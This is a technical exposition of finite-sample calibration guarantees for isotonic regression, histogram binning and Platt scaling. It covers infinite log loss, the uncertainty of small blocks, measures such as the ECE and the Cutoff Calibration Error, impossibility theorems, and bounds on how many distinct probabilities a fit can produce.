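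Ties at the top score make a probability of 1 less likely, because every calibration case with that score must be positive for the fitted probability to be 1. With clipping, which *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) uses in its experiments, a new score above every calibration score can also receive a probability of 1.

### Infinite log loss

The error at the ends is small on average, but a single negative given a probability of 1, or a single positive given a probability of 0, makes the average log loss of a whole test set infinite. In the example with a true rate of 0.9, about one new case in 1,000 is a negative that is given a probability of 1. The block at 1 varies in length between calibration sets and is sometimes absent. Allowing for this, the chance that a test set contains at least one of these negatives is a little under one half for 1,000 cases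 and more than 80% for 10,000.

Isotonic regression can give a new case's true class a probability of 0, which makes the log loss infinite. With n calibration cases, the chance of this is at most 2/(n + 1), whatever the distribution. A new negative can receive a probability of 1 only if it scores higher than every negative in the calibration set, which makes it the highest-scoring negative among all n + 1 cases. Since the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, the chance of this is at most 1/(n + 1). The same limit applies to positives that receive a probability of 0, and adding the two gives 2/(n + 1). A large test set will still usually include some cases with infinite loss.

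Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015) observed these infinite losses in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*. They trained six kinds of classifier on 4,000 cases from the Adult data set, a common benchmark, calibrated them on another 1,000, and tested them on the remaining 43,842. The limit above allows up to 88 infinitely penalized cases on average in a test set of this size. Isotonic regression had an infinite log loss for all six classifiers, while Platt scaling, whose probabilities never reach 0 or 1, had a finite loss every time. Isotonic regression still had a better Brier score than Platt scaling for five of the six. When they used the full training set of 32,561 cases, with larger calibration sets, the log loss was still often infinite, and for the support vector machine it was finite for only one of the ways they divided the data.

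Berta and colleagues give the same warning. They describe the isotonic fit as starting with a block at 0 and ending with a block at 1. This is typical of a good classifier, but it happens only when the lowest-scoring calibration case is negative and the highest-scoring one is positive.

Analysts often avoid infinite log loss by moving every probability of 0 or 1 slightly inwards, a fix that Vovk and colleagues call ad hoc and don't use. The average log loss then depends on the size of the shift. With a shift of 10⁻¹⁵, each case that would have had infinite loss has a loss of 34.5 instead, so one such case per 1,000 adds 0.035 to the average. With a shift of 0.001, it adds only 0.007.

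### When the labels are coin flips

The failure is clearest when the score is uninformative. Suppose every label is a fair coin flip unrelated to the score, so the true rate is 1/2 everywhere. With probability 1/2, the case with the highest score is positive, and the fit assigns it a probability of 1. Independently, with probability 1/2, the case with the lowest score is negative, and the fit assigns it a probability of 0. The fit avoids both errors only if the highest-scoring case is negative and the lowest-scoring case is positive, which has probability 1/4. So with probability 3/4, at least one fitted probability is wrong by 1/2.

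When the labels are fair coin flips, the probability that the fit issues a 0 or a 1 is the same for ten calibration cases as for ten million. Only the share of new cases affected changes. Each end block where the fit issues a 0 or a 1 contains two calibration cases on average, so it covers about 0.2% of new cases at n = 1,000 and 0.0002% at n = 1,000,000. Ordinary isotonic regression therefore cannot guarantee a bound on the error of every issued probability, even though its average error can shrink. The probability of issuing a 0 or a 1 is lowest for fair coins. If the labels are unrelated to the score and 5% of them are positive, it rises to about 95%, and in most cases the fit issues a 0 at the bottom.

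The blocks in the middle are wrong too, though by less. For coin flips, the average ECE on new cases is close to

(1/n) × [d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n)],

where d(m) is the average distance between 1/2 and the share of heads in m flips. This follows from a property of random sequences closely related to Sparre Andersen's theorem: the tight string under the cumulative counts has on average 1/m pieces of length m, and the share of heads in a piece of that length varies just as it would in m ordinary flips. For n = 1,000 the formula gives 0.025. Giving every case the observed base rate would have an average error of about 0.013. Isotonic regression thus roughly doubles the error by searching for a trend that doesn't exist, while its in-sample ECE is zero.

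### How uncertain are the blocks in practice?

Nyberg and Klami measured the uncertainty of isotonic blocks on data from online shops, where the classifier predicts which visitors will buy something. For each block they computed a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a probability of 95% given the data and a starting assumption. They assumed that, before seeing any labels, every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The width of the interval then depends only on the numbers of positives and negatives in the block:

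| Positives in the block | 95% credible interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 0.09 to 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.22 to 1 | 0.78 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.76 to 1 | 0.24 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.19 |

Their main data set contains 200,000 visitors who had loaded more than two pages, of whom 4.8% bought something. They set aside a third for testing and fitted isotonic regression to the rest. The fit had 45 blocks, and the widest interval was 0.81, the maximum for any block. Only a block with one buyer and one non-buyer has an interval that wide, so even with about 133,000 calibration cases, one of the probabilities was based on two visitors.

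Nyberg and Klami repeated the analysis on three data sets, with between 4.8% and 8.0% buyers, splitting each at random 30 times. The widest interval averaged 0.66, 0.71 and 0.69, so the earlier result was not due to an unlucky split. Intervals this wide are typical of blocks with only a handful of cases. Nyberg and Klami explain that when positives are rare, isotonic regression makes its smallest blocks among the highest probabilities. A shop looking for likely buyers therefore gets its least reliable estimates for the visitors most likely to buy.

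The intervals are only a rough guide. They treat each block as if it had been chosen before seeing the labels, so they do not correct for using the data twice. Nyberg and Klami also call the block estimates unbiased, which is true of bins fixed in advance but not of the blocks at the ends. However, the intervals also start by assuming that all rates are equally likely. When only one visitor in twenty buys, a starting assumption closer to that rate would make the intervals for small blocks narrower.

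The widest interval also applies only to the worst block. A block with two of 133,000 calibration cases covers about 0.0015% of new visitors, so it has almost no effect on average measures. When Nyberg and Klami merged blocks until no interval was wider than 0.1, the Brier score on the test set changed by less than 0.03%. Before the merging, however, the fit predicted a 50% chance of buying for the few visitors in the two-case block, ten times the base rate, based on a single purchase.

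## What would a finite-sample guarantee say, and which methods can have one?

A finite-sample guarantee for a calibration method means that, with a calibration set of size n, some measure of error stays within a tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − α. Every such guarantee needs a failure probability α because the calibration set is drawn at random, and an unlucky draw can make any method inaccurate.

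Such a guarantee is easy to get for a method that always predicts the observed base rate. With 150 calibration cases, the observed rate is within 0.1 of the true rate with probability 90%. Proving a similar guarantee is harder for a map that still separates likely positives from unlikely ones.

### Bounds on the gap at an issued probability

Let f(X) be the probability that the fitted map issues for a new case. The gap at that probability is |E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)|, the distance to the true rate of positives among cases that receive it. A bound on the ECE limits the average gap:

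P( ECE(f) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability here is over calibration sets. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, at least 90% of calibration sets produce a map whose average gap on new cases is 0.05 or less. Some issued probabilities may be off by much more than 0.05 if few cases receive them.

The *marginal* guarantee limits the gap for one new case:

P( |E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α.

This probability is over the calibration set and the new case together. With the same two numbers, someone who draws a calibration set, fits the map and then draws a new case gets a probability within 0.05 of the true rate at least nine times in ten. This allows every map to be off by more than 0.05 for a tenth of the cases, or a tenth of the maps to be off by that much for every case. Gupta and Ramdas therefore warn against reading the marginal form as a statement about any particular fitted map.

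The *every-value* guarantee covers all issued probabilities r at once:

P( |E[Y | f(X) = r] − r| ≤ ε for every issued r ) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability is again over calibration sets. In at least nine sets out of ten, every probability the map outputs, however rarely, is accurate to within 0.05. This guarantee is the strictest of the three and implies the other two with the same ε and α.

In an example by Gupta and Ramdas, a map outputs 0.2 for 90% of cases and 0.8 for the remaining 10%, while the true rates are 0.3 and 0.6. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11. The gap is within 0.1 for 90% of cases, but a tolerance that holds for every output must be at least 0.2.

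### Errors over intervals, and distance from calibration

Many decisions depend only on whether a probability exceeds some threshold. A doctor who intervenes above 80% has little use for the difference between 73% and 74%. With such decisions in mind, Rossellini and colleagues proposed the Cutoff Calibration Error in their 2025 paper:

Cutoff(f) = max over intervals I of | E[ (Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) in I} ] |,

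where 1{f(X) in I} equals 1 if the issued probability lies in I and 0 otherwise. To compute it for one interval, take the cases whose issued probabilities lie there, subtract the sum of those probabilities from the number of positives, and divide by the number of all cases. In the two-probability example, an interval containing only 0.2 has a net error of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An interval containing only 0.8 has −0.02, and one containing both has 0.07. The Cutoff Calibration Error is therefore 0.09.

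Errors in opposite directions cancel within an interval. Suppose a map outputs ten equally common probabilities, 0.30, 0.35 and so on up to 0.75, and the true rates are alternately 0.1 higher and 0.1 lower. The ECE is 0.1. Over any interval, neighbouring errors cancel in pairs, leaving at most one error of 0.1 on a tenth of the cases, so the Cutoff Calibration Error is 0.01.

The measure can also be small when errors are large in intervals that contain few cases. A Cutoff Calibration Error of 0.01 limits the average error to 0.02 in an interval that contains half the cases, but only to 0.5 in one that contains 2%.

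Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran introduced another measure in 2023, the *distance from calibration*. It is the smallest average change that would turn f into a perfectly calibrated predictor g:

dCE(f) = min over calibrated g of E| g(X) − f(X) |.

In the two-probability example, changing 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.8 to 0.6 moves the probabilities by 0.11 on average. If only the score distinguishes the cases, the only other calibrated predictor gives every case the base rate, 0.33, which moves the probabilities by 0.16 on average. The distance is the smaller of the two, 0.11.

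Rossellini and colleagues proved that

dCE² / 9 ≤ Cutoff ≤ ECE.

The right half holds because the net error over an interval can't exceed the sum of the gaps in it. To prove the left half, we divide the range from 0 to 1 into N equal parts and replace every issued probability with the true rate among the cases in its part, which makes the probabilities calibrated. Within each part, the issued probabilities differ from their average by at most 1/N, and the N net errors add up to at most N × Cutoff. So the distance from calibration is at most N × Cutoff + 1/N, and choosing N close to 1/√Cutoff makes this at most 3√Cutoff.

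If the ECE is guaranteed to be at most 0.01, so is the Cutoff Calibration Error, but that only limits the distance from calibration to at most 0.3. Some loosening of the bound is unavoidable. In the two-probability example, the distance (0.11) is larger than the Cutoff Calibration Error (0.09), and Rossellini and colleagues construct maps for which the distance shrinks only as the square root of the Cutoff Calibration Error.

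### What each measure means for decisions

Suppose someone acts whenever f(X) is at least τ, with a loss of τ for a false alarm and 1 − τ for a miss. Losses in this ratio make τ the best threshold for calibrated probabilities. If the probabilities are miscalibrated, this person might do better by reinterpreting them, for instance by treating a forecast of 70% as 50%.

No reinterpretation can reduce the average cost by more than the ECE. Suppose the map outputs p for cases whose true rate is q. The decision on these cases is wrong only if τ lies between p and q. A wrong decision costs |q − τ| more on average than the right one, which is at most the gap |q − p|. The average of this gap over all cases is the ECE.

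The Cutoff Calibration Error gives a similar limit, but only for *monotone* reinterpretations, which either preserve the order of the forecasts or reverse it throughout. These can save at most twice the Cutoff Calibration Error. Preserving the order amounts to moving the threshold, so decisions change only for probabilities in the single interval between the old threshold and the new one, and the saving is at most the net error over that interval. Reversing the order can change decisions on two intervals, which is why the limit is twice the error.

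In the map with ten alternating errors, moving the threshold could therefore save at most 0.01 per case. Someone who knew about the alternation might save more, but would need a rule that switches repeatedly between acting and not acting as the forecast rises. Rossellini and colleagues consider this an unrealistic standard, since nobody takes an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Their objection is fair for people with one threshold and no further information, but weaker when software applies the rule, because software can follow any pattern it has learned from past cases.

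Both limits extend from single thresholds to bounded proper scoring rules, which average the loss over many thresholds. Conversely, *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* proves that if no order-preserving reinterpretation of the forecasts reduces the loss by more than a small amount under any of these rules, the Cutoff Calibration Error is at most of the order of the square root of that amount. A large Cutoff Calibration Error is therefore a sign that some decision-maker could gain by adjusting the forecasts.

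A small distance from calibration gives no such assurance. Rossellini and colleagues show this with an example that can be put in terms of weather forecasts. Suppose it rains on 75% of days. A forecaster who announces 75% every day is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster announces 74% on the days when it will rain and 76% on the days when it will stay dry. Someone who carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 75% then carries it on exactly the dry days. With a loss of 0.25 for each miss and 0.75 for each false alarm, the average loss is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. Carrying the umbrella only on the rainy days would bring the loss to zero, and always carrying it would give an average loss of 0.19.

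| Measure | Map issuing 0.2 and 0.8 | Forecaster announcing 74% and 76% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap at any issued probability | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| ECE | 0.11 | 0.385 |
| Cutoff Calibration Error | 0.09 | 0.195 |
| Distance from calibration | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The second forecaster's distance from calibration is only 0.01, because changing each forecast by one percentage point makes them all 75%. Both the ECE, 0.385, and twice the Cutoff Calibration Error, 0.39, are just above the 0.375 that reversing the forecasts would save.

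Rossellini and colleagues found the same difference in a simulation. They fitted logistic regressions to 500 cases each, in 100 runs where the true curve departed from the logistic shape to varying degrees. When the ECE or the Cutoff Calibration Error was small, the decision-maker could gain little by reinterpreting the scores. The distance from calibration was a poor guide to the possible gain and at times was almost unrelated to it.

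Supporters of the distance value it because it changes little when the forecasts change little, whereas the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.385 between the two forecasters. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, showed that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm exists, and that the number of examples needed to estimate it grows with the number of distinct cases in the population. Rossellini and colleagues were therefore too optimistic in grouping it with the Cutoff Calibration Error as easy to estimate from data. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces a newer measure and presents it as the first that both protects every decision-maker and can be estimated at nearly the best possible rate.

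### Why a strictly increasing map cannot have a distribution-free guarantee

Platt scaling and temperature scaling fit strictly increasing maps, so different scores always receive different probabilities. Gupta and colleagues proved that, for any α below one half, no such method can have a distribution-free marginal guarantee with a tolerance that shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem concerns classifiers with continuously varying scores, such as logistic regression and most neural networks.

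1. Suppose the method has a marginal guarantee. Then the interval from f(X) − ε to f(X) + ε contains the true rate among cases given f(X) with probability at least 1 − α.

2. Under a strictly increasing map, the cases that receive a given probability are exactly the cases with a given score. The interval therefore contains the true rate at that single score.

3. Now draw a huge number of cases from the original source and treat them as the whole population. No two of them have the same score, so the "true rate" at each score is the label of the one case there, either 0 or 1. A distribution-free guarantee also holds for this population, so the interval must contain the new case's label with probability at least 1 − α. But if the population is much larger than n², a sample of n + 1 cases almost never includes the same case twice, and it then looks exactly like a sample from the original source.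 So the interval must contain the label under the original source too.

4. Let the labels in the original source be fair coin flips. An interval that contains only one of the values 0 and 1 contains the next label half the time. To succeed more often than that, the interval must sometimes contain both values, which is possible only if ε is at least 1/2.

A tolerance of 1/2 is worthless, because a forecaster who always predicts 50% achieves it without any data. Gupta and colleagues state a smaller lower bound on the tolerance, (0.5 − α)/2, which is 0.2 when α = 0.1. This bound is enough for their conclusion because it does not shrink as n grows.

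Platt scaling does well on the coin flips because its curve is nearly flat at 0.5, the true rate. But it fits the same flat curve to a sample from the population in which every score has its own fixed label, and there the curve is wrong by about one half for every case. The n labelled examples aren't enough to tell which of the two populations they came from. A method that gives many scores the same probability has an easier task, because the true rate in a large group of scores is about one half in both populations, and the calibration cases in the group are enough to estimate it.

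The theorem means that any guarantee for Platt scaling has to assume something about how the true rate varies with the score. It is not evidence that Platt scaling calibrates badly in practice, because real classifiers rarely produce anything like a population in which the label changes erratically from one score to the next.

Platt scaling can also fail simply because its curve has the wrong shape. Rossellini and colleagues describe a source with only four scores, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, where the best logistic curve misses the true rates. More data does not help, and even the distance from calibration stays above zero.

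### A limit on the number of distinct probabilities

The 2020 theorem also rules out an ECE bound that shrinks to zero for strictly increasing maps. If the ECE is at most c, the gap exceeds √c in at most a fraction √c of cases, so such a bound would imply the marginal guarantee that the theorem rules out.

In 2025, Rossellini and colleagues extended this to methods of every kind and to a fixed n. Suppose that, for every distribution, a method keeps the ECE to at most c with probability at least 1 − δ. Then, for any distribution, at most n² distinct probabilities account for a share 1 − γ of new cases, with probability at least

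1 − 2e(c + δ + 1/n) / σ².

Here e is about 2.718, γ is any chosen share of the cases, and σ² measures how random the labels are. Specifically, σ² is the least that any group containing a share γ of the cases can contribute to the average label variance. So if c and δ are small and the labels are noisy, the method can give most cases only a limited set of probabilities.

The proof again replaces the source with a finite population, this time of n² cases, which is large enough that n draws are all different at least half the time. If the map gave most of these cases their own probabilities, the true rate at each of those probabilities would be a single case's label, 0 or 1, and the ECE would be large.

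The theorem gives a useful bound only for strict guarantees. For coin-flip labels and γ = 1/2, σ² is 1/8. The probability is then at least 91% with c = δ = 0.001 and n = 10,000, but the lower bound falls to 9% with c = δ = 0.01 and n = 1,000. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, since a map can have only two values and both can still be wrong.

The limit does not apply to the Cutoff Calibration Error, for which even a strictly increasing map can have a distribution-free guarantee. Rossellini and colleagues obtain one by adding a check to Platt scaling. After fitting the curve, they compute its Cutoff Calibration Error on the calibration set. If the error exceeds a chosen threshold, they discard the curve and predict the base rate for every case. The guarantee holds either way, but if they discard the curve, the map no longer distinguishes between cases.

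### The guarantee for histogram binning

Histogram binning issues one probability per bin, and it has the strictest kind of guarantee. The derivation is short when the bins are fixed in advance. Suppose there are B bins with N calibration cases each. Within a bin, the labels are independent draws with the same true rate, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed share:

P( |share − true rate| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

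The chance that at least one of the B bins fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, 2B exp(−2Nε²). This step is called a *union bound*. Setting the sum equal to α and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2N) ).

With 10 bins of 100 cases each and α = 0.1, ε = √(ln 200 / 200) = 0.16. So with probability at least 90%, all ten issued probabilities are within 0.16 of their true rates. Covering all ten bins instead of one increases the tolerance only from 0.12 to 0.16. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many cases per bin.

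Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable labels possible. Gupta and colleagues used an inequality based on the observed variance, which helps when positives are rare. For a bin of 1,000 cases, 1% of them positive, again as one of ten bins at 90% confidence, their formula gives a tolerance of 0.028, compared with 0.051 from Hoeffding's. But with 100 cases, it gives 0.20, worse than Hoeffding's 0.16.

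In practice, the bin edges come from the data. Gupta and colleagues use one part of the calibration set to choose the edges and the other to estimate the shares, so their proof has to allow for error in the edges, bins that receive fewer cases than expected, and error in the shares. With these allowances, the proof requires about 17,500 cases for a marginal guarantee with ε = α = 0.1 and ten bins.

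Gupta and Ramdas could drop the data split because the cases between two bin edges behave like independent draws even without it. The cases that form the edges are the exception, so the method leaves those cases' labels out of the averages. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to each bin.

With B bins, this leaves out B − 1 labels in total, and N in the formula becomes n/B, rounded down, minus 1. The original form of histogram binning keeps the edge cases in the averages, which changes each share very little and adds at most 1/N to the tolerance, where N is now n/B rounded down. Gupta and Ramdas assume that no two scores are equal and break ties at random if some are.

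For ten bins and ε = α = 0.1, the every-value guarantee now needs about 2,900 cases. The marginal guarantee needs about 1,500, because a new case falls into a single bin and so the proof doesn't need a union bound. The average ECE over calibration sets is at most √(B/(2n)), which is 0.07 for ten bins and 1,000 cases. On credit card default data, the version with splitting reached the marginal target with 1,000 cases, and the version without splitting reached it with 500. The new bound is therefore about three times the number of cases needed in practice, while the old bound was more than seventeen times.

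Using fewer bins puts more cases in each bin and gives the guarantee a smaller tolerance, but it also leaves fewer distinct probabilities. Gupta and Ramdas call this balance subjective. For α = 0.1, they suggest 5 bins for 1,000 cases, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, with tolerances of about 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06.

### The case the theorem left open

The 2020 theorem does not rule out a guarantee for isotonic regression or histogram binning. With the step-function rule for new scores, isotonic regression gives every score in a block the same probability, so the map is not strictly increasing. It produces at most n distinct probabilities, far below the limit of n² in the 2025 theorem. Gupta and colleagues named both methods as exempt and wrote that they could potentially have distribution-free guarantees, but proved one only for histogram binning. A year later, Gupta and Ramdas listed isotonic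 regression among the methods that use the same labels twice and for which a guarantee might be possible.

Isotonic regression therefore lacked a guarantee because nobody had proved one, not because of the theorem. The derivation for histogram binning does not apply, because it fails when the labels help to choose the blocks. According to Rossellini and colleagues (2026), whether isotonic regression controls the ECE was an open problem until their own bound settled it.

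Plain isotonic regression can't have a useful every-value guarantee at any n, because in the coin-flip case the fit often gives a probability that is wrong by 1/2. Gupta and Ramdas saw the same weakness on the credit card data, with 3,000 and 7,000 calibration cases. Isotonic regression did well on the marginal criterion but failed the every-value one, because its errors were small in blocks with many cases and large in blocks with few.

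## What has been proved about isotonic regression on new cases?

Isotonic regression makes its worst errors in small blocks, so its average or net error can still be bounded. The bound can't be zero, because a finite sample doesn't reveal even the base rate exactly, as *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* points out. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes isotonic regression as calibrated on new cases only asymptotically, which is true of exact calibration. The theorems on new cases bound the error at a given n or give a rate at which it shrinks.

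The results differ mainly in what they assume about the *true curve*, which gives the true rate of positives at each score. Older results assume that this curve never decreases. In *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2023), van der Laan, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues assumed only that its rises and falls add up to a finite total. Rossellini and colleagues bounded the Cutoff Calibration Error in 2025 and the ECE in 2026, both without assuming anything about the curve.

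| Result | Assumption about the true curve | Error | Order of the bound | Cases needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation of a monotone curve | Never decreases | Distance from the true curve, and so the ECE | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| van der Laan and colleagues | Finite total of rises and falls | Root-mean-square gap, and so the ECE | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| Rossellini and colleagues (2025) | None | Cutoff Calibration Error | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
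| Rossellini and colleagues (2026) | None | ECE | n^(−1/6) · √(ln n) | More than 64 times as many |

### If the true rate never falls as the score rises

Older results treat isotonic regression as a way to estimate a curve. Let f(X) be the fitted probability for a case X, and g(X) the true rate of positives at its score. If the true rate never decreases as the score rises, the average of (f(X) − g(X))² over new cases shrinks at the rate n^(−2/3), and its square root at the rate n^(−1/3). Zhang (2002) and Yang and Barber (2019) proved bounds of this kind, and *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* cites Yang and Barber for the rate.

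Such a bound also limits the ECE. The true rate among the cases given a probability v is the average of g(X) over those cases. Its distance from v is at most the average distance between g(X) and v, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the first quantity but not in the second. Averaging over all issued probabilities gives

ECE ≤ E| f(X) − g(X) | ≤ √( E( f(X) − g(X) )² ),

and the right side is of order n^(−1/3). *UCCI* (2026), a paper on choosing which language model should handle a query, derives its calibration guarantee in this way.

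This route can show that the ECE shrinks to zero only if the fit approaches the true curve. Suppose the true rate is 0.6 in the lower half of the scores and 0.4 in the upper half. With plenty of data, isotonic regression gives nearly every case a probability close to 0.5. The fit stays 0.1 away from the true curve however large n becomes, so the bound never falls below 0.1. But the ECE itself shrinks to zero, because half of the cases given 0.5 are positive.

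A decomposition by van der Laan and colleagues separates the two kinds of error:

average squared distance from the true rate = average squared gap + distortion.

The distortion is the variance of the true rates among cases that the map gives the same probability. In the example, the average squared distance is 0.1² = 0.01, and all of it is distortion. Distortion makes the map less informative, but it isn't a calibration error, so a theorem about calibration doesn't have to bound it.

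### If the curve has bounded variation

The *total variation* of a curve is the sum of all its rises and falls. A curve that climbs from 0.2 to 0.6 and then drops to 0.3 has a total variation of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. A curve has *bounded variation* if this sum is finite. Such a curve may jump or fall as the score rises. The condition excludes only curves that go up and down so often that the sum is infinite.

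Van der Laan and colleagues studied predictions of how much a treatment would help each patient. Nobody can observe this effect directly, because a patient either receives the treatment or does not. Their method therefore estimates the effects first and then applies isotonic regression to the estimates, and their bound includes a term for errors in the first step. Ordinary labels don't require that step, so the term drops out and the bound on the average squared gap is of order n^(−2/3). The ECE is at most the square root of the average squared gap, so its bound is of order n^(−1/3).

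Van der Laan and colleagues remark that their arguments also apply to classification. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* gives the proof for ordinary isotonic regression, including the case of 0/1 labels. In that paper, new scores get their probabilities by linear interpolation, as in scikit-learn.

The proof rests on one quantity that is easy to compute both on the calibration set and on new cases. Let h(v) be the signed gap at an issued probability v, meaning the true rate among cases given v, minus v. Now consider the average of

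h(f(X)) · (Y − f(X)).

On the calibration set this average is zero, because the differences Y − f(X) add up to zero within each block and h(f(X)) is constant there. Among new cases where f(X) = v, Y − f(X) averages h(v), so the expression averages h(v)², the squared gap. The calibration error on new cases is therefore the difference between the population average and the sample average of the same expression.

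If h were chosen in advance, this difference would be of order 1/√n or less. But h depends on the fit, which depends on the labels, so the proof bounds the difference for every h that could arise. This step requires bounded variation. Averaging a curve within blocks can't create new rises and falls, so the true rate, as a function of the issued probability, has no more total variation than the original curve.

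This keeps the set of possible functions small. If D is the root-mean-square gap, the difference between population and sample is at most of order √(D/n). Since the difference equals D²,

D² ≤ C · √(D/n), and so D ≤ C^(2/3) · n^(−1/3),

where C is a constant. This is the rate in the theorem.

The theorem gives no numerical value for the constant, which depends on the total variation of the true curve, and a user doesn't know that variation. If a population has a million different scores, each with a fixed label of 0 or 1, the curve has bounded variation, but its total variation may be in the hundreds of thousands. The rate may then be uninformative until n is enormous.

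The 2023 guarantee from van der Laan and colleagues is asymptotic, because without a constant nobody can compute a bound for a particular calibration set. It also requires bounded variation, which is a mild condition on the distribution, although van der Laan and colleagues called the guarantee distribution-free and thought it settled a question Gupta had listed as open in 2022.

Van der Laan and colleagues also proved that calibration barely reduces accuracy. For ordinary labels, it raises the root-mean-square distance from the true rates by at most an amount of order n^(−1/3). According to *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference*, the fitted map approaches the best non-decreasing function of the score at the same rate, and for 0/1 labels this result needs no assumption about the true curve. In the example with rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the best non-decreasing function is the constant 0.5.

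### Net errors over intervals, for any curve

Rossellini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Cutoff Calibration Error ≤ ( 30 + 2√(2 ln(2/δ)) ) / √n.

Everything on the right side is known in advance, so this is a finite-sample guarantee. It assumes independent draws and a classifier that does not depend on the calibration cases. The labels can be any numbers from 0 to 1, such as the share of a loan that a borrower repays.

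A short argument explains why the error shrinks as fast as 1/√n. Take any interval of issued probabilities. Because the map never decreases, the cases that receive these probabilities are the cases whose scores lie in some interval A. On the calibration set they make up whole blocks, so their net error is zero. A net error on new cases can therefore arise only from *sampling error*, the difference between the calibration set and the population. It has two parts:

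- the sampling error in the share of all cases that are positive and have scores in A
- the sampling error in the sum of the issued probabilities in A, divided by the number of all cases

The error in the sum of the probabilities can also be bounded, even though the labels determine the fit. A probability of 0.7 is above exactly 70% of the levels t between 0 and 1, so the sum is the average, over all levels t, of the number of cases in A with a probability above t. For each t, these cases again form an interval of scores. The error in the sum is therefore no larger than the largest sampling error in the share of cases in any interval.

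Both parts now concern intervals of scores, and the sampling error for all intervals at once is of order 1/√n under any distribution. For 0/1 labels, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the sum of the two parts by 4√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)). With δ = 0.1, this bound is 5.4/√n, while the formula of Rossellini and colleagues gives 34.9/√n, so their constant is far from the best possible for classification.

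The argument works for any non-decreasing map that agrees with the isotonic fit at the calibration scores, including linear interpolation. It does not depend on the number of blocks.

The theorem also bounds the distance from calibration to order n^(−1/4), because that distance is at most three times the square root of the Cutoff Calibration Error. According to Rossellini and colleagues (2026), a theorem in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2025) essentially bounds the distance from calibration too.

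A bound on the ECE is harder to prove because errors in different blocks no longer cancel. Each block is an interval, so its gap, weighted by its share of cases, is at most the Cutoff Calibration Error. With k blocks, this gives

ECE ≤ k × Cutoff Calibration Error.

This would be enough if k stayed fixed as n grew, but k can grow like n^(2/3), and n^(2/3)/√n = n^(1/6) increases with n. The 2026 proof improves on this by finding the largest possible k and using a bound on sampling error that is smaller for small blocks.

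### How many different probabilities can a fit contain?

With 0/1 labels, each block's value is a fraction a/b, where a is the number of positives in the block and b is the number of cases. Different blocks have different values, because PAV merges blocks with equal values or, if it doesn't, they issue the same probability and can be counted as one block. Small blocks have few possible values. A block of one case can only have the value 0 or 1. Blocks of two add only 1/2, since 0/2 is 0 and 2/2 is 1. Blocks of four add only 1/4 and 3/4, since 2/4 is 1/2.

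A fraction in lowest terms needs a block with at least as many cases as its denominator. To get as many different values as possible out of n cases, use the fractions with the smallest denominators and give each the smallest block that can produce it:

| Block size | New values | Values so far | Cases used so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/3, 2/3 | 5 | 10 |
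| 4 | 1/4, 3/4 | 7 | 18 |
| 5 | 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 | 11 | 38 |
| 6 | 1/6, 5/6 | 13 | 50 |

With 18 cases, isotonic regression can therefore produce at most seven different probabilities. The construction by Rossellini and colleagues gives a sequence of labels that reaches this maximum:

| Labels, from the lowest score to the highest | Fitted probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
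| 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1 |

Within each row the positives come first, so PAV merges the whole row into one block. The averages increase from row to row, so no two rows merge. A nineteenth case can't add an eighth value, because a block with a new average needs at least five cases.

For large n, suppose the construction uses all blocks up to size K. There are about K²/2 fractions between 0 and 1 with denominators up to K. About 61% of them, or 6/π², are in lowest terms, which leaves about 0.30K² different values. Their blocks use about 0.20K³ cases. Setting this equal to n gives K ≈ 1.7n^(1/3), and the largest possible number of values is about

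3/(4π²)^(1/3) · n^(2/3) ≈ 0.88 n^(2/3).

For 1,000 cases the formula gives 88, and the exact maximum is 89. Rossellini and colleagues checked by computer that the exact maximum exceeds the formula by at most 0.63n^(1/6) for every n up to 2 × 10²³. In 2023, Dimitriadis and colleagues had proved a bound of 3n^(2/3), or 300 values for 1,000 cases. The constant 0.88 can't be lowered further, because for every n some sequence of labels reaches the exact maximum.

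The number of blocks is also the number of straight pieces in a string pulled tight under the cumulative counts. The string bends only at points with whole-number coordinates. Jarník proved in 1926 that a strictly convex curve of length L passes through at most about 1.29L^(2/3) such points, and Rossellini and colleagues point out the similarity to the question of how many pieces the string can have.

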